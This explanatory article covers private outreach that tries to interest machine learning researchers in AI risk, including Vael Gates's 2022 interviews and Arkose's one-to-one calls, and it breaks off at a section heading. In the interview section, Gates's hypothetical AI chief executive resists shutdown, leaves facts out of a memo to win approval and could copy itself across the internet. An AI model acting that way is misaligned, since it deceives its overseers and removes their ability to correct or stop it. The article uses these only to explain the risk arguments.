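# Private outreach to machine learning professors and lab researchers about AI risk: one-to-one calls, conference programmes and invitation-only workshops

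## Why organisations approach established researchers privately

AI safety is the research field concerned with preventing advanced AI systems from causing large-scale harm, including human extinction. Its best-known branch, alignment, aims to make AI systems reliably pursue human values and interests. According to *AI safety fieldbuilding*, a guide by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, a few dozen people worked full time on reducing risks from advanced AI in 2017, and more than a thousand did by 2025. Part of that growth came from field-building, which is work meant to increase the number, skill or influence of people in a research field.

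Much field-building aims at students and recent graduates. Since about 2015, however, a few organisations have also tried, largely out of public view, to interest established researchers in AI risk. These are professors, postdoctoral researchers, senior engineers and laboratory scientists who have published in machine learning, the branch of computer science behind current AI systems. Organisers usually find them through the field's three major conferences, NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, which publish the names of their accepted authors. They then send an invitation, usually by email, to people with whom they have had no prior contact. This is called cold outreach, and its basic measure is the response rate, the share of people contacted who respond. Each organisation does its own counting, so response rates are not always comparable.

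### The case for senior people, and the case against

A professor's opinion of a subject matters even if the professor never works on it, because professors steer doctoral students towards topics, hold grants and review other people's papers. In *Lessons learned from talking to >100 academics about AI safety*, Hobbhahn (2022) draws on between 100 and 200 conversations, most of them with fellow doctoral students in Europe. He came to think that whether academics see AI safety as a reasonable subject or as science fiction may matter more than he had first supposed, because they teach the next generation and take part in funding decisions.

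Experienced people can also contribute sooner. An undergraduate who becomes interested in AI safety is years away from independent research and may have changed plans by then. A professor already has the training, and often students and a salary. Arkose, a non-profit that held one-to-one calls with mid-career machine learning professionals, made this argument to funders and added that a call could make the most difference to people who had heard little about AI safety. 80,000 Hours describes a field with many early-career people and few experienced managers, where employers may struggle to fill a job, particularly a senior one, even when it draws hundreds of applicants.

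However, senior people seem harder to persuade. In Hobbhahn's experience, postdoctoral researchers and professors were the most dismissive group. He suggests this may be because their status depends on their present field, he was junior to them, and they had lived through enough cycles of hype to distrust large claims about AI. He had spoken to only a handful of professors, though, and some were intrigued. *Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field building insights* draws on more data and reports a similar pattern. In a survey by AI Impacts, a group that polls machine learning authors, respondents with five years' experience or less tended to be more sympathetic to alignment research. Hobbhahn also found that even people who agreed that the problem was serious rarely did anything differently, and many preferred to redescribe their existing research as safety research.

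Student outreach also has a better record. Asya, who wrote *The case for AI safety capacity building work*, works at Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety work formerly called Open Philanthropy. In 2023 the funder surveyed 329 people who worked on global catastrophic risks or seemed likely to, and asked them to name, without prompting, the four main influences on their careers. A quarter named a university group and a fifth named 80,000 Hours. The funder was reporting on projects it funds, and it surveyed people already in or near the field. Few professors had received a private call about AI safety by 2023, so such calls could hardly have appeared in the answers, however well they worked. The survey is good evidence that student groups work, but weak evidence that outreach to senior researchers does not.

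A clumsy approach can also do damage. 80,000 Hours warns that the most capable people are especially valuable to reach and may be easier to discourage, because they have high standards and good alternatives. Arkose said it avoided growing quickly partly because it did not want AI safety to look junior or inexpert to experienced professionals. Asya lists alienating potential sympathisers among the harms of the whole line of work, but judges that the benefits have outweighed the harms.

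### How much machine learning experts know about AI safety

Private outreach assumes that many competent researchers have never properly encountered the arguments about AI risk. One reason to expect this is that researchers worried about existential risk from AI built their own intellectual ecosystem outside the universities, as Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* recounts. Hobbhahn saw the effect first-hand when doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers tended to take papers seriously, even ones that had not been peer reviewed, but not blog posts.

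The most direct test is *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025). "P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, and 111 (about 10%) took part. Two thirds of the respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were AI safety researchers, mostly from the fellowship programme that supported the study.

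Respondents rated their familiarity with eight concepts, four from standard machine learning and four from AI safety, on a five-point scale from "never heard of it" to "know it well". The safety concepts were the alignment problem, scalable oversight (methods for evaluating and controlling AI systems as they become more capable than people), instrumental convergence (the tendency of intelligent agents to pursue certain sub-goals, such as self-preservation, whatever their final goals) and coherent extrapolated volition (the proposal that AI should pursue what humanity would want if it were wiser and better informed). The table shows the share of respondents who had never heard of each concept or had only heard of it.

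| Concept | Academics | All respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Coherent extrapolated volition | 80% | 77% |
| Instrumental convergence | 70% | 63% |
| Scalable oversight | 63% | 58% |
| The alignment problem | 30% | 33% |
| Markov random fields | 44% | 41% |
| Empirical risk minimisation | 26% | 43% |
| Logistic regression | 0% | 2% |
| Machine learning algorithms | 0% | 0% |

According to the paper's abstract, only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence. This is a mistake, because 21% is the share who knew the concept well or fairly well, and another 16% or so knew a little. The lower half of the table also calls for some caution. Roughly two in five respondents were just as unfamiliar with two textbook machine learning ideas, so not knowing a specialist term is common among specialists of every kind. People can also hold an idea without knowing its name. Although 63% were unfamiliar with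 instrumental convergence, 51% agreed that self-preservation and control drives will emerge spontaneously in sufficiently advanced AIs, which is close to what the term means.

Field argues more broadly that scepticism about AI risk may come more from unfamiliarity than from considered disagreement. Some of the figures support this. Among respondents who knew scalable oversight well or fairly well, 15% agreed that people can always just turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the rest. The correlations are modest, however. Familiarity with instrumental convergence correlated at −0.23 with the belief that catastrophic risks are overstated, so it accounts for about 5% of the variation in that belief. Some of that correlation probably comes from the safety researchers in the sample, whose work makes them both familiar with the terms and concerned about the risks. Causation could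 also run the other way, since people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it.

In an experiment within the survey, Field randomly assigned each respondent one of four short readings. Three warned about advanced technology, and the fourth was a magazine article on AI that mentioned neither human-level AI nor extinction. Beliefs barely moved after any of them, and the differences between readings were not statistically significant. Only 87 people remained by that stage, about 22 per reading, so only a large effect would have shown up. The result is still evidence against the idea that brief exposure is enough. Supporters of private outreach can fairly reply that a five-minute text not written for the individual reader is a poor substitute for a conversation, but the survey did not test conversations.

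People interested in AI safety may have been more willing to answer the survey, in which case the true level of familiarity is lower. The survey also dates from before 2025, and Field notes that expert opinion on AI can shift within a few years.

### Three formats, and what privacy buys

An organiser typically emails a researcher, talks with them one-to-one by video for half an hour or an hour, and follows up with reading or introductions. Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford, held 97 such interviews in 2022 and later founded Arkose. Gates writes in *Resources I send to AI researchers about AI safety* that the follow-up material grew out of an email draft. It listed academics who were actively publishing and recruiting students, so that newcomers could see that the subject had a place in universities.

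Conference programmes reach researchers where they already gather. A programme may be an evening social, a workshop that accepts papers, or a prize competition with a safety theme. The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, has used all three. This is the least private format because conference attendees can usually walk in, but conversations at a social are as unrecorded as phone calls.

The organisers of an invitation-only meeting choose everyone who attends. The Alignment Workshops, the main series of this kind, began with 80 researchers in February 2023, according to *Alignment Workshop Talks*, and drew over 300 to the December 2025 meeting described in *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025*. People can ask FAR.AI, the non-profit that now runs the workshops, to consider them by filling in the short *FAR.AI Events Expression of Interest Form*, which covers their position, organisation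 and focus and warns them not to expect a reply.

Organisers accept the small scale of these formats partly because they want researchers to speak candidly. The academics Hobbhahn spoke to knew that working on AI safety could mean fewer publications and less respect from colleagues, and such people may find it easier to ask a naive question or admit to being worried when no colleague is listening. Employees of AI companies also risk having their remarks taken for company policy. Events are therefore off the record by default. The version of this rule in *London Alignment Workshop*, for a meeting in March 2026, covered every interaction at the venue and on the event's online platforms. Press could attend but could report a conversation only if the participant clearly agreed, while speakers in the plenary room could choose to go on the record. Such rules plausibly make people franker, but this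 remains an assumption, since nobody seems to have compared what the same researchers say in private and in public.

The evidence is somewhat better for the other benefit, which is that the organiser can start from what the researcher already does. Hobbhahn found that the most helpful thing he could offer was concrete options tied to a person's current work. He suggested research on reward design to people in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error from a reward signal, and interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks, to people who worked on those networks. People were less likely to take him seriously if he opened with human extinction, though many conversations reached the subject after half an hour. A pilot study by Gates's group, *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?*, found that machine learning researchers preferred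 the more technical and less philosophical introductory texts. This is consistent with Hobbhahn's experience, though only 28 people completed the study.

Working privately limits how many researchers an organisation can reach. Arkose held 311 calls in about eighteen months, and Gates, in a retrospective on its predecessor, the AI Safety Field Building Hub, called the format unmatched for personalisation but tiring to carry out. Privacy probably limits the public evidence even more. When a reader asked whether Arkose had tracked the later careers and publications of the people it called, Arkose replied that caution over data privacy made it hard to share specific successes. It offered interested donors summaries of calls that had gone particularly well or badly, which it said it could not publish. A funder could therefore judge the work better than an outsider could, and almost all the public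 figures come from the organisers themselves.

### Four grades of evidence

Henrike Vos, an invented example, is an assistant professor who trains robots by reinforcement learning. An outreach group finds her name on an ICML paper and emails her. In March she takes a forty-minute call, and the caller suggests she would be well placed to study badly specified rewards, which a system can earn in ways its designers never intended. She fills in a feedback form that evening. The following March she publishes a paper on the subject.

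The number of people reached is the weakest evidence, because it would include Vos even if she had hung up in irritation after five minutes.

What people report afterwards is more useful. Vos ticks a box saying the call will bring forward her involvement in AI safety by one to three months. Arkose calls this measure "acceleration", meaning how much sooner a person expects to become involved because of a call. It is a forecast by someone who has just had a pleasant conversation and may want to be polite, and people who disliked their call may not return the form.

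Vos's paper belongs to a higher grade of evidence, which covers what people do after a call. An outsider can read the paper and judge its quality. But connecting it to the call requires knowing that the call took place, which the group has promised to keep confidential.

The highest grade concerns the programme's counterfactual effect, which is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. One of Vos's doctoral students might have proposed the same topic in January, in which case the paper would have been written anyway. If there was a 90% chance that Vos would have written it without the call, the call's expected effect was a tenth of a paper, and if the chance was 20%, it was four fifths of one. The published paper looks the same in both cases. In a retrospective, Gates wrote that the output that mattered was the number of "counterfactual people" who take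 up alignment research, and acknowledged that the project had not carried out an impact assessment.

The result can depend on guesses about this last quantity. 80,000 Hours reports that nearly 1,000 former students of BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, now work full-time in the field. It reasons that if the courses raised each person's chance of joining by only about 10%, they would account for nearly 100 of those careers. At 2%, they would account for about 20, and nobody can tell from the head count alone which figure is closer to the truth.

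An outreach group could in principle measure its effect by emailing a random half of its list and comparing the two halves a year later, but low response rates make this hard. Suppose it emails 1,000 researchers and leaves 1,000 alone, 20 of those emailed take a call, and 4 of the 20 write a safety paper they would not otherwise have written. If about 50 people in each half would have written such a paper anyway, chance alone will typically make the two totals differ by around ten, so four extra papers would be too few to detect. Randomising among people who have already agreed to a call would give a much clearer result, but the group would have to turn away or delay some of the few who said yes.

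## Vael Gates's interviews with 97 AI researchers, 2022

In February and March 2022 Vael Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers about the future of their field, and 83 of them later let Gates publish anonymised transcripts. Private outreach rarely leaves such a full record. The project was academic research into how machine learning researchers react to the argument that advanced AI could cause human extinction. Gates made the argument to them and debated their objections, so an interview was much like an outreach call. Gates described the work as outreach when advertising that summer for people to continue it.

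### Whom Gates reached

According to *Interviews*, the index page for the project's publications, Gates selected 92 of the interviewees at random from submissions to NeurIPS or ICML in 2021. The other five were recommended and were generally senior people at particular organisations.

The invitation looked like an ordinary academic request for survey participants. It introduced Gates as a Stanford postdoctoral researcher studying how productive AI researchers see the future of their field, and it offered payment. It gave two sample questions, one about the largest benefits and risks of AI and one about what the researcher would like colleagues to believe. It did not mention AI safety. Gates (2022) explained in a talk at Stanford in June that mentioning risks from advanced AI might have biased the sample.

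Replying to an online question about the emails, Gates recalled that the response rate was usually below 5%, so 92 interviews would have taken at least 1,800 emails. The recipients were drawn at random, but Gates thought the low response rate had favoured friendly, sociable people who had time to spare and who liked talking about their work, wanted to help or wanted the money.

Many participants were early in their careers, and the median age was about 30. There were 38 doctoral students, seven undergraduate or master's students, eight postdoctoral researchers and 15 professors of various ranks, and most of the rest were research scientists or engineers. Two thirds worked only in universities, 57 worked in the United States and 87 were men. Because nearly half the participants were students, the results are a weaker guide to how professors react than the phrase "AI researchers" might suggest.

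### What happened in an interview

Gates interviewed about three researchers a day by video, for 40 to 60 minutes each. Gates began with open questions about what excited and worried them about AI, and what the world might look like in 50 years or more. Most of the researchers had not thought that far ahead.

Three core questions followed. Before the first, Gates described the past decade's progress, from the deep learning breakthroughs of 2012 to the language model GPT-3, and asked the researcher to imagine that investment and technical improvement continued. Gates then asked whether and when anyone would build AI able to do all current human jobs, including those of a scientist or a chief executive. Gates called this artificial general intelligence (AGI) and admitted the definition was imprecise.

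The second question introduced the alignment problem through an imaginary AI chief executive. Its owner tells it to maximise profit without exploiting people, running out of money or causing side effects. Nobody knows how to fully translate such wishes into something a program can optimise. Gates asked what the researcher thought of the argument that highly intelligent systems would fail to pursue exactly what their designers intended, and that this would be dangerous.

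Gates's third question was about instrumental incentives, the idea behind instrumental convergence. The AI chief executive notices that some of its plans fail because people shut it down. It cannot reach its goal while switched off, so it has a reason to prevent a shutdown even without a built-in wish to survive. If it needs human approval for a plan and its managers want a one-page memo, it could leave out facts that might lead them to refuse. Gates asked whether this was a valid reason to expect danger.

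Gates answered many of the researchers' objections. When some said that people could physically stop a dangerous AI, Gates replied that a system as intelligent as a person might foresee this and copy itself elsewhere on the internet. Some thought human intelligence was too special to reproduce, and Gates pointed out that evolution had produced it without any engineer. Others observed that people are badly aligned with one another too. Gates accepted this but argued that most people have little power and share a biology and much of their culture, whereas an AI might be powerful and share neither. Gates was more sympathetic to the view that nobody can predict the failures of future systems until those systems are closer, and thought this would be a good reason to wait if AGI were centuries away.

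Gates debated the interviewees, which is unusual in research interviews, and was not a neutral party. In the June talk, Gates said there was a very good possibility that AGI would kill people now alive. Arguing with people will give an interviewer a different picture of their opinions than only listening would, but it is a fair way to test the arguments on specialists who can answer back.

Some conversations ran out of time before reaching the third question. When time remained after it, Gates asked about policy, colleagues' attitudes, whether the researcher would work on alignment and, in later interviews, whether they had changed their mind about anything.

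### Reactions on the day

About three quarters of interviewees (73 of 97) said at some point that AGI would eventually arrive. A third of those 73 thought it might come within 50 years. Those who thought it would never come usually said they could not see it emerging from current progress.

Both risk arguments divided the group. Of the 95 people who responded to the alignment argument, 55 called it valid at some point, as did 55 of the 91 who responded to the argument about instrumental incentives. These counts are generous because they include anyone who accepted the argument at one point and rejected it at another. Fifty-eight people called the alignment argument invalid at some point, so at least 18 took both positions in under an hour. Presumably some were thinking aloud and others were responding to Gates's replies.

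The most common objections to the alignment argument were that researchers would solve the problem in the normal course of development, that people would test systems before releasing them, and that perfect alignment was unnecessary. Interviewees who objected to the argument about instrumental incentives most often said that designers would not write an objective that created these incentives or that human oversight would catch the problem. Another 17 people thought misuse of AI was a bigger problem than misalignment.

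The table gives the results that matter most for outreach. Its last column counts everyone who did not answer a question as a "no", so the figures there are lower limits.

| Result | Yes | People who answered | Share of answers | Share of all 97 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed their mind about something during the interview | 24 | 58 | 41% | 25% |
| Potentially interested in working on alignment | 13 | 55 | 24% | 13% |
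| Lasting effect on beliefs, five to six months later | 42 | 82 | 51% | 43% |
| New actions at work, five to six months later | 12 | 82 | 15% | 12% |

The first two percentages are inflated because Gates tended not to ask people whether they had changed their minds if it seemed very unlikely, especially if they seemed frustrated with the interview. Gates also tended not to ask about working on alignment if a person had rejected the arguments or thought AGI impossible. The true share who changed their minds on the day is probably between 25% and 41%, and the change may not have been towards greater concern.

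Almost all of the 13 potentially interested people said they would need to learn more, or need a specific research question or an incentive. Another three already worked on alignment. Those who declined often said they had other priorities, were not close enough to the forefront of AI, or wanted to see the problem in current systems first. Gates came to believe that many had understood the question as whether their current research could accommodate such a project. Hobbhahn's conversations had suggested the same.

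### Five to six months later

On 29 July 2022 Gates emailed 86 of the interviewees to ask permission to publish anonymised transcripts of their interviews. The other 11 had agreed to publication before being interviewed. The email also asked whether the interview had had a lasting effect on the person's beliefs, and whether it had caused them to take any new actions in their work. After a reminder, 82 of the 86 (95%) replied.

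Of these, 42 reported a lasting effect on their beliefs and 12 reported new actions at work, which fits Hobbhahn's observation that agreement rarely changes behaviour. The new actions were self-reported, with no paper or project that an outsider could inspect. Gates acknowledged that it was hard to know what the new actions were or how people's beliefs had been affected, though comments that some people added suggested that the answer about beliefs meant something to them.

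The question about beliefs did not ask which way they had changed. Of the 47 people who had called the alignment argument valid, 21 reported a lasting effect, as did 21 of the other 35, most of whom had rejected it. Supporters of outreach would hope for a higher rate in the first group. Some sceptics may have become more worried over the following months, while others may have found the discussion interesting or left with better reasons for their scepticism. The 51% figure is good evidence that the conversations were memorable, but it does not show how many people became more concerned about AI.

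Nine of the 47 people who had accepted the alignment argument reported a new action, compared with three of the other 35. None of these 12 had told Gates that they were interested in working on alignment. Seven had said they were not, and the other five had no recorded answer. Of the 13 people who had said they were interested, 11 replied to the follow-up, and none reported a new action.

All seven actions came from people who had declined, which suggests that enthusiasm at the end of a call may be a poor guide to whether someone will act, but the sample is small. If the actions had been distributed at random among the 28 people who had declined and the 11 who were interested, all seven would have come from decliners about 8% of the time. Someone who declined to change fields could also have acted in a smaller way, such as by mentioning the subject to a student.

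### Could Gates have predicted who would respond well?

Gates spent more than 40 hours searching the interview data and a 2022 survey by AI Impacts for signs of which researchers would respond to a conversation. Knowing this could help organisers email fewer people and waste less time.

Some characteristics did correlate with sympathy, which Gates measured as accepting both risk arguments. The clearest was university ranking. Researchers at better-ranked universities were somewhat more likely to accept both arguments, with a correlation of −0.37 across 67 people, which accounts for about 14% of the variation. People who accepted the arguments also had a higher average h-index, a measure of how much others cite a researcher's papers.

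Researchers in reinforcement learning and statistical inference seemed more receptive than those in computer vision. But most fields had fewer than 20 people, and assigning fields from the interviews often gave different results from using Google Scholar profiles. Gates called the analyses by field chaotic and warned readers not to trust them, but still planned to approach more people in the first two fields and fewer in computer vision.

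The number of comparisons is another reason for caution. Using the fields people gave in their interviews, the analysis tested 372 correlations between 12 answers and 31 personal characteristics. About 19 would be expected to pass the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance by chance alone, and 17 did. With the Google Scholar fields, 26 out of 360 passed. The link with university ranking is stronger than most, but would not survive a strict correction for so many tests.

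Gates found that neither a person's expectations about when AGI would arrive nor their view of the risk arguments predicted whether they would report a lasting effect from the conversation or a new action. With 82 people and yes-or-no answers, the study could have missed a modest link, though a strong one would probably have shown up.

One interview answer did predict a lasting effect on people's beliefs. Those who said they had changed their mind were much more likely to report an effect months later, with a correlation of 0.49 across 50 people. Of those who said they had not, 19 answered the follow-up, and none reported a new action. Gates recommended asking people whether they had changed their mind as a test of whether a conversation had gone well. The question may be useful for that, although part of the correlation could come from people giving consistent answers to the same interviewer.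 It can't help decide whom to email, because nobody can answer it until the conversation is over.

### How far the results can be trusted

The greatest weakness is the lack of a comparison group. The interviews ended in early March 2022, and several striking AI results followed in April and May, including the large language model PaLM and the image generator DALL-E 2. A researcher whose views shifted that spring might have credited the interview when it had only made them more receptive to those results. Russia also invaded Ukraine during the interview period, and Gates thought the news might have made people more willing to believe that the world was unstable.

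Gates could have included a comparison group by asking half of the interviewees only the open questions, without the risk arguments, and sending everyone the same follow-up. With about 40 people in each half, a gap in lasting effects between 51% and, say, 20% would have been clear. A gap in new actions would probably have been too small to detect.

Participants also sent their follow-up answers to the person who had interviewed them. Gates had paid them and had a friendly conversation with them for most of an hour, so answering "no" might have felt ungracious. The high reply rate means that non-response could not have changed the result much, since the share reporting an effect would fall only to 49% even if all four people who did not reply had felt none. But it also shows how much goodwill participants had towards Gates, which makes polite answers more likely.

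The original interviewees were volunteers, and perhaps one in 20 of the researchers emailed agreed to talk. The 12 people who reported new actions were therefore probably fewer than 1% of those Gates contacted for the main study. For an organisation planning cold emails, that is a more realistic yield than 15%, though still reasonable if the actions were substantial.

Another problem is that one person, who had not conducted the interviews, assigned most of the labels used to turn the transcripts into numbers. Gates made occasional corrections but did not check every label. A labeller can easily let a participant's other answers influence a doubtful case. The transcripts are public, so an outsider could label them again.

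The whole study, including the follow-up, took place before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. At the time, 76% of interviewees had heard of AI safety and 41% had heard of AI alignment. A caller today would probably find it easier to persuade researchers that powerful AI is possible, since the usual reason for doubt was the limited progress they could see. But fewer researchers would be hearing the arguments for the first time, and almost all of those who took new actions in 2022 had never heard of AI alignment before their interview.

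### From the interviews to Arkose

Gates drew practical conclusions from the conversations before the follow-up results were in. One was that organisers sometimes treated researchers like impressionable students. Gates thought people with established careers had more settled views and would change them only through a dialogue that took those views seriously. Another was that the choice of interviewer mattered. Gates was friendly, knew the arguments and had a Stanford position, and suspected that researchers would be less open with someone they saw as an outsider.

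In late July 2022 Gates launched the AI Safety Field Building Hub with money from the FTX Future Fund, the philanthropic arm of a cryptocurrency exchange. The first project on its list was to train other people to hold similar conversations with researchers. Gates called it the riskiest of the projects and was prepared to abandon it quickly, because a bad conversation with a senior researcher could do more harm than a bad one with a student. FTX collapsed in November, Gates stopped hiring, and the hub had closed by February 2023.

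The hub paid for the analysis of the interviews and for a website, AI Risk Discussions, that presented the results to technical readers. Maheen Shermohammed wrote the statistical analysis. Lukas Trötzmüller wrote an interactive guide that let visitors choose the objection closest to their own view and read a reply. The site also held the 83 transcripts, a reading list and suggestions for people who wanted to help. Gates hoped people would forward it to researchers who would never take a call. Two interviewees, the computer scientists Michael Littman and David Duvenaud, agreed to let Gates publish their interviews under their names.

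Gates's talk about the project also became outreach material. In *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?*, a small pilot study by Gates's group, the talk ranked second overall, behind a series of essays by the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt.

Gates then founded Arkose, which kept the format of the interviews, but its calls no longer had to serve as research. Professionals could apply for a call, and the caller could spend it relating research directions to the person's own work. Many of the 2022 interviewees had said they would need this before they could consider working on alignment.

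## Arkose: from a cold email to a one-to-one call

Between December 2023 and June 2025, Arkose held one-to-one calls with 311 machine learning professionals, more than three times as many as Gates had interviewed in 2022. Most had received an unsolicited email, and the others applied for a call or came through a referral. Nearly all the figures on this work come from Arkose, which produced them mainly for donors, job applicants and people considering a call.

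### The callers

Arkose started with three people. Gates held the calls, and Zach Thomas and Audra Zook ran operations. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, a philanthropic body, paid for the work. At first Arkose relied mostly on email and did little to advertise itself. Later, in *Offering AI safety support calls for ML professionals*, Gates publicly invited professors, doctoral students, and researchers and engineers in industry to request a call. Arkose described its audience as "mid-career", but it called doctoral students as well as established researchers.

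In early 2024 Gates tried to hire a second caller. According to Arkose's *AI Safety Call Specialist (9-month fixed term)*, the new hire would hold several 30-minute calls a day and handle the emails and introductions that followed each one. Arkose wanted someone who could explore other people's views while arguing for their own, and who could skim a paper's abstract and explain the main idea to a specialist. Applicants had to play the caller while Gates played the researcher. Gates had concluded from the 2022 interviews that the choice of interviewer mattered, and the role-play was an easy way to test applicants before they spoke to professors.

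Arkose does not seem to have filled the post. Victoria Brook took over as executive director in the summer of 2024 and held the calls herself, while Gates moved to FAR.AI and stayed on as an adviser. In *Victoria Brook*, she describes a background in medicine and neuroscience at the University of Edinburgh, followed by work for several small AI safety organisations. Unlike Gates, she could not introduce herself as a Stanford researcher. Gates reviewed some of her calls with enthusiasm. Maris Sala, who had helped set up training programmes in AI safety, became operations lead.

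Arkose reported a total of 223 participants when Gates had held 153 calls and Brook 81, which adds up to 234 calls. The difference is probably due to second and third calls with the same person, since about 4% of participants had more than one.

### Choosing whom to email

Arkose kept a database of authors with work accepted at NeurIPS, ICML or ICLR. In late 2023 it ranked them by how likely they seemed to be interested in AI safety and started with the most promising. Gates had already searched the 2022 interviews for signs of who would be receptive and found only weak ones, so the ranking can't have been very precise.

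Each week Arkose emailed 200 to 500 people from the database and invited them to book a call. Overall, 2.3% of the emails got a response. Gates's emails in 2022 usually had a response rate below 5%, even though they offered payment and did not mention AI safety.

When a reader assumed that such individually tailored outreach must take a lot of time, Arkose replied that its first email was "only very coarsely personalised", for example by whether the recipient worked in a university or in industry. Arkose saved closer tailoring for people who had already agreed to talk. This makes sense at such a low response rate, because spending ten minutes tailoring each email would take about seven hours of writing per response.

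People could also apply through Arkose's website without receiving an email, and anyone who knew a suitable researcher could fill in a referral form. Some came through 80,000 Hours or MATS, a programme that pairs new AI safety researchers with mentors. Arkose tried to increase these referrals but concluded that much of its counterfactual effect came from direct outreach. Someone referred by MATS has already found the field and would probably get advice elsewhere, which is less likely for a professor who has never thought about AI risk.

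### What happened on a call

Gates advertised calls of 30 to 45 minutes. They lasted 37 minutes on average, with the shortest taking 10 minutes and the longest 79.

When someone had come through a cold email, the caller usually began with the reasons to worry about large-scale risks from AI, including risks to human survival. The caller then discussed technical safety research close to the person's own field and suggested ways to get involved that suited their situation, such as jobs, grants, training or collaborators. If the person already had plans, the caller commented on them. The two could then agree on a goal, and Arkose would check later whether the person had met it.

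Arkose put the case for concern first, although Hobbhahn had found that academics were less likely to take him seriously if he opened with human extinction. The people Arkose called had accepted an invitation from an AI safety organisation and would have expected the caller to explain the worry, whereas those Hobbhahn spoke to had not necessarily come to discuss AI risk.

A 37-minute call left much less time than Gates's 2022 interviews for the serious dialogue that Gates thought necessary to change an established researcher's views. Those interviews had sometimes run out of time before covering all the arguments, and an Arkose caller also had to discuss the research and the next steps.

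Referred participants, by contrast, usually knew the arguments already, so the caller could spend the time on what AI safety organisations were looking for and on next steps. Salman Mohammadi, a research engineer, wrote that Gates had explained the skills that leading safety teams wanted, and that the advice suited experienced people, for whom the commonly suggested routes into the field may not work.

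The testimonials that Arkose published on its website mostly describe this second sort of help. Brad Knox, a research associate professor of computer science, already knew that his ideas were close to those of alignment researchers and wanted a guide to the community and its funding. Wolfgang Slany, a professor at Graz University of Technology, was pleased to talk to someone who shared his concerns. None of the named people describes starting as a sceptic and changing their mind. Calls may still have persuaded some people, since Arkose chose the testimonials and someone who had only recently become interested might not want to say so publicly. But the testimonials suggest that calls were easiest to appreciate for people who already wanted to get involved and needed guidance.

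Knox also had several calls and emails with Gates, which was unusual, since about 96% of participants had a single call. Arkose defended single calls as a balance between volume and quality, because one good conversation could give a professional a fairly thorough introduction and leave time to reach many others. It also acknowledged the risk in this approach, since changing research direction in mid-career is hard and Arkose was asking it of people who had often only just heard the arguments.

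### The pitch to professors

Arkose found that presenting a call as careers advice often did not suit academics, because a professor who wants to work on AI safety may only need to change what they study, while an engineer usually has to change jobs.

The caller would emphasise the good that AI safety work could do and its legitimacy as a serious research field, whose papers appeared at top conferences and whose projects won grants. The caller would then describe in more technical detail where the field overlapped with the professor's own research. Arkose thought the field had become broad enough that there was usually some overlap. Finally, the caller would mention any open grant programmes that fitted the professor's work and suggest checking Arkose's list the next time they needed money.

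This pitch addressed the career worries that academics had raised with Hobbhahn. Professors also have doctoral students to support and need projects that will lead to publishable papers, so a grant programme gives them a practical reason to act even if the arguments about catastrophe have only half convinced them.

The weakness of this approach is that a professor can easily agree without changing their research. A professor who hears that their work already overlaps with the field, and that money is available, has an incentive to relabel it, as many of the people Hobbhahn spoke to preferred to do. Arkose's caller could try to prevent this by pointing to a specific open problem, but would rarely have a second conversation to find out what the professor had done.

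Arkose's *Learn more context on large-scale risks from advanced AI* gives an idea of what a professor might hear about. On 27 May 2025, its list included grant programmes at the UK's AI Security Institute, the US National Science Foundation and the philanthropic organisation Schmidt Sciences. Some of the deadlines had already passed, including the one for Open Philanthropy's request for proposals on technical safety research. Even the closed programmes helped make the case that the field was legitimate, because they showed that large, familiar institutions had paid for this kind of work.

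### After the call

Of the 311 participants, 114 (37%) set a goal that Arkose could check on later. Gates had also promised to support participants for six months as needed, such as by helping them choose between options or telling them about new openings.

For participants who wanted to talk to a specialist in their area, Arkose kept a list of AI safety experts, which had grown to 41 people by the time Arkose closed. It matched participants with experts by research interests and career stage, and introduced them only when the fit was good. The expert could discuss a particular project or give a more technical overview of the literature than Arkose's caller could.

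Arkose followed up on some of these email introductions six weeks later. Of the 14 participants who replied, nine had spoken to the expert. Six of them called the connection valuable and three called it extremely valuable. Nine experts who had spoken to a participant also gave feedback, and seven of them were positive. These numbers are small, and people who ignored an introduction may well have ignored the request for feedback too. Even among the participants who replied, five had not spoken to the expert after six weeks.

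Participants could read from Arkose's *AI Safety Papers*, a list that a panel of experts helped to select. It opened with four overviews of the risks and then grouped papers by research area, including evaluating dangerous capabilities, interpretability, robustness, scalable oversight and deceptive behaviour by AI systems. Someone who had studied how tiny changes to an image can fool a classifier, for example, would find papers on similar attacks against language models. A few sentences explained why each area mattered for safety, which a specialist might otherwise have had to work out alone.

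The list also included essays by the machine learning researchers Jacob Steinhardt and Sam Bowman. In Gates's pilot study, *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?*, these essays had come first and third among the materials tried out on researchers.

The website also had a database of AI safety researchers, which Arkose adapted from an older one by Sören Mindermann. Visitors could filter it by institution and role, and see which professors were looking for doctoral students or postdoctoral researchers. Other pages advertised jobs, computing resources and events. The events included the Center for AI Safety's conference social and FAR.AI's Alignment Workshop, for which the site linked to an expression of interest form. A researcher who first heard from Arkose through a cold email could therefore end up at a closed meeting run by another organisation.

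### Who Arkose reached

Of the 311 people, 179 (58%) came from emails to conference authors. The other 132 came through referrals, applications and other routes, and were generally more familiar with AI safety.

In May 2025, when Arkose had called almost 300 people, it judged that 46% of those from direct outreach had no prior knowledge of AI safety. Another 25% were "sympathetic", meaning that they had, for instance, heard vague versions of the arguments but were largely unfamiliar with the field. The caller made this judgement after the call, so it depends on what came up in conversation and on how much knowledge the caller expected. If these shares are right, roughly 80 of the 311 participants were complete newcomers from cold emails, and about 45 more were nearly new.

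The remaining 29% already knew something about the field, although Arkose had found them through a conference list. Perhaps they were more likely to accept because they recognised the subject. That would be a problem for any group trying to reach newcomers by cold email, since people who know least about AI safety have the least reason to reply.

Arkose did not track location closely and had this information for only 56% of calls, mostly those from direct outreach. Of these, 90% were with people in the United States, the United Kingdom or elsewhere in Europe, where AI safety organisations were already concentrated. Only 17 were with people in other places, such as China, South Korea and Singapore. The figures do not show whether Arkose emailed few people in Asia or few of them accepted.

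### Where the funnel leaked

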